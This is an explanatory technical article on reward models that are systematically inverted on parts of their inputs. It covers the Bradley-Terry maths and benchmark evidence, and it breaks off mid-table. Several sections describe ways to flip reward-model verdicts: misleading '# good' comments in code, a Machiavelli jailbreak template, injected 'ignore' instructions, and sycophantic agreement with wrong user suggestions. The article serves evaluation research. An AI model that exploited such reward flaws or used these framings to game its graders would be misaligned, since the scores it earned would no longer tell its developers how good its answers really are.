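# Reward models that are systematically inverted within particular subdomains

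## What does it mean for a reward model to be inverted on part of its inputs?

A reward model is a machine-learned model that scores text in place of human judges while developers build a language model. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, with higher numbers for better responses. Developers use reward models because training requires judging far more text than people could read. A reward model is usually a language model itself. Engineers take a pretrained network and replace the output layer that predicts the next word with one that turns the network's internal state into a single score, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. Reward models range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

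A reward model is inverted on a describable part of its inputs if it reliably ranks the worse response above the better one there, even if it ranks most responses correctly overall. Every reward model makes mistakes, but many of them are scattered rather than concentrated in this way. A developer who uses the model to choose between two answers on the inverted part will do worse than by tossing a coin.

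### From preference pairs to a score

The training material consists of preference pairs. A person reads one prompt with two responses and marks the better response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Automatic checks and other language models can supply these labels too, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, point out. To turn such pairs into a scorer, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

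P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs, the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's to get the margin. The sigmoid function σ converts the margin into the probability that the model gave to the person's choice, and the loss grows as that probability shrinks. A margin of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. At a margin of 0 the loss is 0.69, and at −2 it is 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The size of the gradient on each score is proportional to 1 − σ(margin), so it is largest for pairs with a large negative margin.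 The loss does not favour a reversed ranking of correctly labelled pairs.

The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the loss nor any ranking under that prompt. A score of 4.5 on one question and 3.0 on another therefore does not necessarily mean that the first answer is better. Sun and Shen (2024) explain in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a scorer only needs to preserve the correct order, so any increasing transformation of the true quality will do. They call this order consistency. An inverted reward model does the opposite, and its scores tend to fall as quality rises.

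In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model being trained) writes responses, the trained reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt and rescales their rewards within that group. A KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from, usually limits this drift. Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without further training, by drawing n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

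Some current reward models give a written verdict instead of a single number. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a generative reward model, a language model that reads the policy's answer alongside a fixed comparison answer and returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The company used it as the primary reward in GRPO for open-ended conversation. Such a model can be inverted in the same sense, because the definition requires only a verdict on each pair.

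A reward model can filter data badly without being inverted anywhere, because filtering compares scores across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models and used each to keep the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses. At the larger of two model sizes, the version with the best within-prompt accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%) selected responses that people had rated 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

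### Accuracy on a slice

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. The formal definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) counts a tie as half a success. We write a(S) for the accuracy on a slice S, the part of the inputs that some rule selects. Guessing gives a(S) = 0.5.

The concordance, 2a(S) − 1, is the share of pairs on which the model agrees with the reference judgment minus the share on which it disagrees. It ranges from −1 to 1. An accuracy of 30% gives a concordance of −0.4. Reversing every verdict on the slice changes a(S) to 1 − a(S) and flips the sign of the concordance, so accuracy on the same slice would be 70%.

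A slice S is inverted when a(S) is reliably below one half, meaning that the shortfall is too large to be explained by chance and recurs on fresh pairs from the same slice. A model that ranks three out of four pairs wrongly doesn't meet this standard, because that could easily happen by chance.

The benchmark must also be pairwise for an accuracy below 50% to indicate inversion. In RewardBench 2, most tests ask for the one correct response among four, so guessing scores 25%. A reward model that scores 40% on the benchmark's instruction-following questions is therefore above chance, although 40% would be below chance on a pairwise test. The 40% also can't be converted into a pairwise accuracy without the individual scores, because the model might rank the correct response second in all the remaining cases or last in all of them.

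Some pairs have no better member, and these do not belong in a(S). Malik and colleagues include requests such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where "red" and "green" are equally good. A reward model that scores "red" higher shows an arbitrary preference, which may do harm of its own, but it is not inverted on that pair because there is no correct ranking to reverse.

### Why the slice rule may not use the errors

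Any reward model with 90% accuracy has 0% accuracy on the 10% of pairs it gets wrong. The same is true of every imperfect model's errors, so this result doesn't distinguish one imperfect model from another. It also can't be used to predict errors, because the only way to tell whether a new pair belongs to this set is to check whether the model gets it wrong.

The rule that defines a slice therefore must not depend on the reward model's errors. "Prompts that ask for Python code" and "pairs in which one response is at least twice as long as the other" both meet this requirement. An auditor can apply either rule to pairs that the model has never scored, and the model's accuracy on those pairs could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

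Searching through many rules brings the problem back in a milder form. Suppose a scorer tosses a coin on every pair, and an auditor cuts the data into 1,000 slices of 20 pairs, each defined by a reasonable rule. The chance of five or fewer correct verdicts in a slice is about 2%, so about 21 slices will show an accuracy of 25% or less. The auditor uses the errors when choosing which slices to report, and so needs new pairs to check whether any of the 21 results is more than chance.

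### Failures that resemble inversion

Chance-level scoring is the failure most easily confused with inversion. The model lacks the information needed to settle the comparison, and reversing its choices would still leave it 50% accurate. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear early example. Its test, Contrast Instructions, pairs similar prompts that call for different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for in computing. Each prompt comes with the answer people preferred for it, and the reward model has to score that answer above the answer to the other prompt. In the paper's illustration, an ordinary reward model scores "Random Access Memory" 0.63 and "Read-Only Memory" 0.87 as answers to the RAM question.

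Reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 53.6% accuracy when they ranked the same two answers under two questions, each of which made a different answer correct. The four datasets covered question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrase. People reached 82.8% in a small check in which three of the paper's authors voted on 100 items. The same reward models scored 75.6% on ordinary test pairs from these datasets. They probably did worse on the paired questions because both answers are fluent and sensible, and only their fit to the prompt separates them. A scorer that ignored the prompt would rank the answers the same way under both questions, so it would be right under one and wrong under the other, for an accuracy of 50%.

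The result on the summarisation set was 47.7%. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because it would take roughly 1,900 independent pairs for a gap of 2.3 points to be two standard errors from chance. Shen and colleagues also held the answer fixed and tested whether its own prompt gave it a higher score than the neighbouring prompt did, which happened 49.4% of the time on average. A result near chance is expected here, because Bradley-Terry training leaves scores free to shift between prompts. Newer reward models do better at matching answers to prompts. In *RMGAP* (2026), where a separate prompt targets the style of each of four responses, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averages about 70%.

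Accuracy near 50% on a broad slice does not rule out inversion on a narrower slice inside it. If a model is right on 80% of one half of the slice and 20% of the other half, its accuracy on the whole slice is 50%.

Reward models are often weaker in one area than in another without being inverted in either. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models for robots with human rankings of robot videos. The models ordered 72 to 77% of pairs as people did for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62% for tool use. Reversing their verdicts on tool use would lower this agreement, so the category as a whole is hard but not inverted. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of reward scores with a public ranking of thousands of things and ideas. The rank correlation was 0.19 among the 100 items people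 rated highest and 0.08 among the 100 they rated lowest. Ignoring ties, these correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 60% and 54%.

Random errors in the training labels do not produce inversion either, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. Suppose people prefer response A to B with probability p, and random errors swap a share ε of the labels. The recorded labels then favour A with probability ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, this is 0.62. The best-fitting reward margin between A and B drops from 1.39 to 0.49 but stays positive.

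Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public dataset of about 160,000 preference pairs, with 10 to 50% of the labels swapped. For the smaller model, swapping 16% of the labels was enough to halve the average margin, while accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% swapped and reached chance only at 50%. Confident correct verdicts almost disappeared, but confident wrong ones did not become more common. Wu writes that the model "loses confidence globally rather than learning an inverted signal". Even with half the labels swapped, the model's scores were not random and still tended to rise with the length of the response. Such a model no longer tracks quality at all, but it can still be reliably wrong wherever the shorter response is better.

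The last of these cases is a sign error over all inputs. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a code change flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The error was in the code around the reward model and affected every input, so restoring one sign fixed it. Reversing the sign everywhere does not fix a reward model that is inverted on only part of its inputs. Suppose a reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly in nine tenths of its inputs and 30% in the remaining tenth, which gives an overall accuracy of 75%. Flipping all its rankings lowers accuracy to 25%. Flipping only those in the inverted tenth raises it to 79%, but this requires knowing which inputs belong to that tenth.

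### Slices of prompts and slices of pairs

Some slices are defined only by the prompt, such as "questions about physics", and include every pair of responses to those prompts. Others also depend on the responses, such as "pairs in which the rejected response is longer". The distinction matters because a reward model can rank one pair of responses correctly and another incorrectly for the same prompt.

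Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark that varies the style of responses separately from their correctness, open with a case of this kind. The prompt concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three responses:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates quantum superposition | 4.48 |
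| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition" | 4.47 |
| Wrong and longer: the entanglement sentence plus a clause on the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics | 4.66 |

The three responses form only two preference pairs, since correctness does not separate the two wrong answers. The correct answer beats the short wrong one by 4.48 − 4.47 = 0.01, so the model ranks that pair correctly. Against the long wrong answer, the margin is 4.48 − 4.66 = −0.18, so the model ranks that pair incorrectly. Accuracy for the prompt is therefore 50%, which looks like guessing, but the model is right where the lengths match and wrong where the rejected answer is longer. Best-of-n sampling over all three responses would return the long wrong one.

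The extra clause raised the score by 0.19, and the correct physics raised it by 0.01. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute the preference to length, but the clause also adds content, and a single prompt cannot separate the two effects. Nor can a single prompt establish an inverted slice, which would require negative margins across many prompts.

A rule such as "the rejected response is longer" selects inputs without using the reward model's errors, as it should, but it does use the reference label. Consider a scorer that measures only length. Its accuracy is 0% where the rejected response is longer and 100% where the chosen response is longer. The first figure meets the definition of inversion, but it can't be used to correct verdicts, because a working system has no label showing which of two new responses is the rejected one. Reversing the verdict whenever the lengths differ would correct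 the pairs where the rejected response is longer but introduce errors where the chosen response is longer. Inversion on a slice of this kind is evidence of a bias towards some attribute.

Inversion is more informative when the rule that selects the inputs doesn't use labels, as with "questions about physics". The reward model's ranking of responses to those inputs then contains usable information about quality, but with the wrong sign, so a developer who knew this could make the ranking more accurate by reversing it.

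### Inverted relative to whom?

The accuracy a(S) is defined only once we specify which judgments count as correct. These reference judgments may come from people, from a test such as running a program, or from another model. Changing them can change the finding even when the reward model stays the same.

Whether a reward model counts as inverted can depend on whose judgments it is compared with. In OpenAI's GPT-2 work, labellers hired to compare summaries strongly preferred a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences over summaries written by people. The researchers disagreed and found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the main point. They suspected that the labellers, who wanted to work quickly, were picking whatever copied the source. On pairs of one copied and one human-written summary, a reward model that had faithfully learned the labellers'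 preference would agree with the labellers well over half the time and with the researchers well under half the time.

Noise in the reference is less troublesome than a difference of this sort. Let q be the share of reference labels that match a careful majority judgment, and m the share of pairs on which the reward model matches that same judgment. If the two kinds of error are independent, then

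2a(S) − 1 = (2q − 1)(2m − 1).

If 70% of the labels are sound, a model that matches the careful judgment on only 20% of pairs will have a measured accuracy of 38%. Independent noise moves measured accuracy towards 50% and can hide an inversion, but it cannot create one as long as more than half of the labels are sound. This may not hold if the labelling errors are correlated with the model's errors. For example, if hurried labellers and the reward model both favour the longer answer, they will make the same mistakes, and the model will appear accurate on a slice where both are wrong.

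In Wu's study, 50 online participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56.1% of pairs; the dataset's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. In 200 trials, Wu also showed participants the response they had not picked and told them they had picked it. Participants failed to notice in 91% of these trials, and many justified the choice they had never made. On pairs where people's preferences are this weakly held, an accuracy somewhat below 50% against single labels is weak evidence about the reward model.

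Reference judgments also change over time. Reflection AI collects new labels every two weeks, with five annotators for each pair, and uses the mean of the three who agree most as the reference. Annotators gave the most weight to coverage of the request when judging early, weaker versions of its model. As the model improved, they gave relatively more weight to focus, meaning the absence of tangents and filler. An unchanged scorer calibrated to the earlier labels could therefore drift towards agreeing with the reference less than half the time on pairs that trade coverage against focus.

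When people disagree for good reasons, choosing a reference means choosing whose preferences count. Suppose 60 of 100 users slightly prefer a terse answer and 40 badly need the long one. A reward model that cannot see which user is asking must rank the two answers the same way for everyone. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, with pairs drawn uniformly, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average probability of winning a comparison rather than by their average benefit. The model therefore ranks the terse answer first, which is right by majority vote, may well be wrong by total benefit, and is inverted for the 40 users. If users were evenly split, accuracy against the labels of randomly drawn users would be 50% whatever the model did, and we could not say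 whether it was inverted without specifying the group or the rule for combining its members' preferences.

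## Which reward models rank worse than chance, and on what?

Dozens of published reward models have scored well below 50% on some part of a benchmark. In nearly all of these cases, researchers had built the response pairs so that a surface feature, such as length or formatting, favoured the worse response. On pairs from ordinary use, the available results by subject range from just above chance to good.

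### When the worse answer has the more elaborate style

The largest set of below-chance results comes from RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example. It has 1,327 prompts covering chat, code, maths and safety. For maths and code, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o solve each problem several times and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, using known answers and unit tests to tell them apart. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into a good answer, and human annotators checked both versions. The safety pairs contain a refusal and a reply that complies. The refusal is correct if the request is harmful, but not if it only sounds alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

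Each response exists in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. GPT-4o produced the plainer versions by rewriting the formatted ones. Pairing every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Rejected: short | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, formatted |
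|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Chosen: detailed, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the three cells in which both responses have the same style. In the Easy cells the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard cells the wrong one does. A reward model that judged only correctness would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard. The styles differ greatly in length. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the formatted wrong ones average 489.

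The best model in the original 2024 results, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy pairs, 74.7% on Normal pairs and 46.6% on Hard pairs. The Hard score is close to chance because it averages four very different domain scores: 28.4% in maths, 30.7% in code, 33.9% in chat and, by implication, about 93% in safety.

These shortfalls are too large to be due to chance. The maths score covers 529 problems with three Hard pairs each. The three pairs share the same content, but even if we count each problem only once, 28.4% is about ten standard errors below 50%. The code score, from 228 problems, is almost six standard errors below. The model had some ability to distinguish correct from incorrect maths answers, since it ranked 65.9% of the pairs correctly when the styles matched. But its preference for longer, formatted text usually outweighed that ability when the two conflicted.

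Of the 36 models in the full results, 26 scored below 50% on Hard pairs overall, and 29 did so on Hard pairs in chat. If a model judged only style, its accuracies on Easy and Hard pairs would add up to 100%, and it would score 50% on Normal pairs. One model from the Tulu 2.5 series comes very close to this in maths, with 88.1% on Easy, 50.9% on Normal and 13.9% on Hard pairs. Its training data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

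The favoured style can also change with the subject. A sister model trained on the Nectar dataset ranks elaborate answers higher in chat, where it scores 74.5% on Easy pairs and 15.9% on Hard ones. In maths it ranks plain answers higher and scores 32.1% on Easy pairs and 63.6% on Hard ones. It is therefore worse than chance on Hard chat pairs and Easy maths pairs.

The evidence for inversion is weak when the styles match. The lowest Normal score in maths is 45.75%, from tulu-v2.5-13b-uf-rm, which is about two standard errors below chance if each problem counts once. A gap that large is unsurprising for the lowest of 36 models, several of which scored close to chance in maths.

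### Newer models

The inversion still appears when developers train on older public data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B on about 75,000 public preference pairs, as a baseline for a method of removing bias. They repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The average accuracies were:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
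| Chat | 90.5% | 73.2% | 29.9% |
| Code | 73.0% | 52.2% | 29.1% |
| Maths | 88.7% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Safety, harmful requests | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.3% | 92.2% | 74.9% |

Across the five runs, the Hard scores for chat, code and maths had standard deviations of 2 points or less, so the inversion is a repeatable result of this data and training method. In code, the Easy and Hard scores add up to 102% and the Normal score is 52%, so the model was scoring responses almost entirely by style. The safety scores are probably higher because a refusal and a harmful answer differ so much in content.

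With this training set, larger versions of Gemma 2 scored only slightly higher on Hard. The average score was 41.5% for the 2-billion-parameter version, 42.4% for the 9-billion version and 44.3% for the 27-billion version.

Better data seems to matter more. Wang and colleagues reprint a comparison from the developers of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. Of the nine earlier models it covers, four score below 50% on Hard pairs, including Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, which scores 47.8% despite an overall average of 72.2%. All eight models in the new series score above 50%, from 54.8% for the smallest to 93.5% for a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 40 million pairs.

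The comparison doesn't give Hard scores by domain, but the averages limit what they could be. The strongest model averages 93.5% on Hard pairs across four domains. Even if it were perfect in three, it would score 74% in the fourth, so it cannot be inverted on Hard pairs across a whole domain. The smallest model could be inverted in at least one domain. For example, if it scored 90% on Hard pairs in safety, it would average 43% in the other three.

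Scores near 50% also vary between publications. Liu and colleagues reported a Hard score of 50.7% for internlm2-20b-reward, while the later comparison gives 62.8% for what appears to be the same model. A Hard score within a few points of 50% is therefore not strong evidence for or against inversion.

### Edits that should not change the ranking

Another way to expose inversion is to edit the text of pairs that reward models rank well, without changing which response is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such edits to pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark on which leading models score above 90%. It tested ten models that were near the top of the RewardBench rankings in December 2024. Seven give scores, and three are generative models that name the better response.

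The edit with the most widespread effect adds a comment to every line of a Python program, "# bad" in the correct program and "# good" in the wrong one. Comments do not affect what a program does, but eight of the ten models fell below 50%. GRM-Llama3.2-3B dropped from 96% to 10%, and the generative Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 21%. When both programs carried "# bad", nine of the ten models still scored 88% or more, so the drops came mainly from the verdicts in the comments rather than from the added clutter.

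A related edit appends the wrong program to the correct one, and the correct program to the wrong one. Every program ends in a return statement, so the added code never runs. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B scored 13% on these pairs, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 15%, QRM-Llama3.1-8B scored 21% and internlm2-20b-reward scored 39%. Four others scored between 47% and 50%, which is too close to chance to count as inversion. The first four models may score low because they give the most weight to the code that comes last.

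Other edits change only the prompt. Some encode it with Rot-13 or Rot-2, ciphers that replace each letter with the one 13 or 2 places later in the alphabet, and the edited prompt explains the cipher. Nine of the ten models still ranked at least 59% of pairs correctly under each cipher, but GRM-Llama3-8B fell from 92% to 28% under Rot-13 and to 19% under Rot-2. The accuracy figures do not explain why it usually picked the worse response, since a model that could not read the prompt might be expected to fall towards 50% or to rely on the responses alone.

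Several reward models reversed their rankings when a jailbreak template wrapped the harmful request in a story or role-play designed to get past a language model's safety training. In one template, Niccolò Machiavelli invents an amoral chatbot that answers every question. Self-taught-evaluator-llama3.1-70B, a generative reward model, preferred the refusal in 91% of pairs when the harmful request appeared on its own, but in only 8% with the Machiavelli template and 12% with another. Since a generative model reads the prompt and both responses as one text, it may have followed the template's instructions itself.

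The reward model internlm2-20b-reward also fell from 87% to 32% with the Machiavelli template. Five of the ten models stayed at 89% or higher, so only some reward models have this weakness.

A milder reversal occurred when Wu and colleagues placed the correct response before the prompt, along with an instruction to ignore it. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench dropped from 87% to 44%, which is 6 points below chance. With 2,985 pairs, that gap is more than six standard errors. The other nine models scored between 58% and 87%.

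Everyday noise mostly lowered accuracy without pushing it below chance. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 91% to 75%. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets lowered accuracy more, leaving most models between 51% and 63%. In maths, the correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench present their final answers in different formats. Swapping the formats lowered the same Skywork model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, but no model fell below 53%.

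### When the user suggests a wrong answer

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has also produced below-chance rankings. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that preference models often favoured agreement over a correct answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

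For each model, the test used only the questions on which that model scored the correct option highest when the user made no suggestion. It then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the model favoured that answer. An ideal model would favour the suggestion 0% of the time when it was wrong and 100% of the time when it was right.

| Reward model | Agreed with wrong suggestion | Agreed with right suggestion |
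|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A model that agrees with a wrong suggestion has ranked it above the correct answer, so the first two models were at most 36.7% and 41.7% accurate when the suggestion was wrong. Both are clearly below chance, since the 95% intervals on the agreement rates extend less than one percentage point either side. The other three models agreed with wrong suggestions less than half the time.

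The two inverted models probably failed for different reasons. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost always favored the user's suggestion when it was correct, so it seems to have been able to identify many of the correct answers that it switched away from when the user was wrong. DeBERTa, an older and weaker model, favored the user's suggestion about equally often whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Some of its initial correct answers may have been right by chance, which would make its preference for the wrong answer less surprising.

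### Weak results that are not inversions

The clearest null results come from pairs that people judged while using chatbots. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models with the votes of Chatbot Arena users, leaving out ties. The models were Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and a private model trained on more than five million human preferences.

| Subject | Pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Private model |
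|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Maths | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |

The Skywork model is not inverted in any of the four subjects, though its coding score is only about two standard errors above chance. It scores 85.7% on the Normal pairs of RM-Bench and 70.1% on the Hard ones. Part of the gap between the RM-Bench scores and those based on users' votes may come from noise in the votes, which would pull measured accuracy towards 50%. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the private model scores higher on the same voted pairs.

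Li and colleagues also ranked 18 language models by the Skywork model's scores and compared the rankings with public leaderboards. The rank correlations were modest but positive, at 0.51 in coding, 0.54 in maths and 0.25 in specialist knowledge.

Results on unedited maths solutions are similar. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025), Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored an incorrect solution above the reference solution in 136 of 4,919 evaluations (2.8%). The worst model, the first version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, did so in more than 12% of evaluations on another set of problems.

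These are shares of all evaluations, including those in which the sampled solution was correct, so they do not convert directly into pairwise accuracy. But the Nemotron model would be inverted only if it made this mistake on more than half of the incorrect solutions, which would require fewer than 272 of the 4,919 solutions to be incorrect.

Robot tasks also yielded no inversion. The three reward models that Tian and colleagues tested stayed above 50% even on tool use, the hardest of seven task types. ReWind was trained on successful recordings and artificially altered versions of them, GVL used GPT-5 to assess video frames, and Dopamine was a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict rewards. The reference judgments came from evaluators who watched real robots and scored each attempt from 0 to 100.

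On pouring and on turning objects to a new position, the three models' accuracies were in the low to middle 60s.

Two recordings suggest that reward models might be inverted on attempts that make visible progress but break a condition of the task, though two are too few to establish this. In one, a robot had to lift a lid without touching a bowl, and all three models gave high rewards even though the lid hit the bowl. In the other, the scores from GVL and ReWind kept rising while the robot spilled nuts beside a plate.

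None of these comparisons separates results by language, dialect or profession. They therefore neither support nor rule out an inversion along those lines.

### Biases without a demonstrated inversion

Efforts to remove reward models' bias towards long answers may have created a bias against them. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models ranked correct answers to school maths questions above incorrect ones, which averaged 184 words. They first used ordinary correct answers, averaging 171 words, and then padded versions averaging 477.

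The older DeBERTa model scored at chance on the ordinary answers and much better on the padded ones. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, did worse when the correct answer was padded and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. These newer models show a bias against length, but they are inverted only if their accuracy falls below 50%.

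Hedging is harder to classify. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When the same wrong answer was written in a hedged and a direct version, all five models scored the direct version higher significantly more often than not.

Fein and colleagues hold that an unbiased reward model should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer. By that standard, all five models are inverted on these pairs. Someone who considers the two versions equally bad would call the models' preference arbitrary rather than inverted.

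The researchers also tested whether the reward models could match stated confidence to correctness. They appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and recorded which label each model scored highest. They then computed the rank correlation between that label and whether the model had answered correctly. An inverted model would favour high confidence on the questions it got wrong, giving a negative correlation. The five correlations ranged from 0.001 to 0.35, so calibration in this test was weak or absent but not inverted.

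The same study found that reward models favoured certain positions in a list of options, with differences of 2 to 28% between positions. Their scores also correlated with how closely a text resembled the output of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, and the strongest were between 0.2 and 0.4. Such biases could reverse the ranking of two responses otherwise close in quality, but the correlations alone do not identify a subdomain where this happens.

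### Slices of pairs and slices of prompts

Most of the clear inversions are on sets of pairs selected using the reference label, such as RM-Bench's Hard pairs and the programs with misleading comments. Without the label, we could select the maths pairs in which the styles differ, but we couldn't separate Easy from Hard. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranks 58% of that combined set correctly, so reversing its rankings would make them less accurate.

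The sycophancy results cover only prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer. A suggestion can be spotted in the user's message, but identifying the wrong ones requires knowing the correct answer. If half of users' suggestions were right, AllenAI-Llama-8B could be correct on as many as 71% of the prompts that contain a suggestion.

Only the ciphers and jailbreak templates produced clear inversions on slices defined by the prompt alone. Reversing GRM-Llama3-8B's verdicts on Rot-2 prompts would raise its accuracy from 19% to 81%. Reversing the Self-taught evaluator's verdicts on harmful requests in the Machiavelli template would raise its accuracy from 8% to 92%. The refusal is always the correct response in those pairs, though, so this result doesn't show how the evaluator would rank two refusals or two harmful answers.

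All of these inversions also involve constructed inputs. GPT-4o made the mistakes in RM-Bench's maths solutions while trying to solve the problems, but the contrast in style comes from rewriting the solutions. The rewriting makes it easier to attribute the reversal to style. However, we can't infer from these results how often a language model in training would produce an elaborate wrong answer alongside a plain correct one.

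The natural pairs are closer to ordinary use, but their published accuracies are averages over whole subjects, which can hide a narrower subdomain where a model is inverted. Coding, for example, has only 195 human-judged pairs, so a subdomain containing a tenth of them would have about 20, too few to detect anything but a very strong reversal.

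## Why does ordinary training produce a reversed ranking and not just an uncertain one?

Ordinary training reverses rankings when a reward model learns to favor a surface feature, such as length, that usually accompanies the better response. On pairs where the feature accompanies the worse response, the model still favors the feature, so it ranks the worse response higher instead of becoming uncertain. Conflicting objectives and disagreement among raters can also reverse rankings.

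### A scorer with two features

Suppose a reward model scores each response as a × quality + b × length, with a and b both positive. Let Δq be the quality of the better response minus that of the worse one, and Δℓ the same difference in length. Then

margin = aΔq + bΔℓ.

Δq is always positive, so the margin can be negative only if the better response is shorter. The ranking flips when −Δℓ > (a/b)Δq. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and a quality difference of 1, the better response loses once it is more than 2 units shorter:

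| Length of the better response | Margin | Probability that the model gives to the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units longer | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 92% |
| Same length | 1 | 73% |
| 3 units shorter | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |

This model can detect quality, and it weights a unit of quality twice as heavily as a unit of length. It still misranks every pair like the last one, because the two responses differ three times as much in length as in quality. Its accuracy on a slice made up of such pairs is 0%, even though it gives the better response a 38% chance of being preferred in each pair. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so a mild preference for the worse response lowers accuracy as much as a strong one.

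An even simpler scorer shows how training produces a positive b. Suppose the model's only input is which response is longer, and labellers chose the longer one in 60% of pairs. The best-fitting margin in favour of the longer response is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. That probability is correct on average, but the model always ranks the longer response first, so it is wrong on every pair in the 40% where labellers chose the shorter one.

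Training leaves the minority reversed even though the Bradley-Terry loss pushes hardest on pairs with negative margins. At a margin of 0.41, each pair in which the shorter response won pushes b down with a force of 0.6, and each pair in which the longer one won pushes it up with a force of 0.4. Shorter responses won 40 pairs for every 60 that longer ones won, so the two forces cancel and b settles at that value.

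Length would receive no weight if the labels depended only on quality and the model could measure quality perfectly, even if length and quality were closely correlated. The weight becomes positive if labellers like length for its own sake, or if the model judges quality imperfectly and length provides further evidence of it. Moya and colleagues, cited in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), give a similar analysis of DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on preference pairs. They trace reliance on a surface feature to the feature's average bias in the pairs and its correlation with the features that matter.

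Inversions should therefore appear where quality is hard to judge and the surface difference is large.

### Length in preference data

Labellers choose longer responses more often in public preference data. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured this in three datasets and trained a reward model on each, starting from the 7-billion-parameter Llama. They then had a language model write eight responses to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward and length.

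| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response chosen | Reward model accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (question answering) | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
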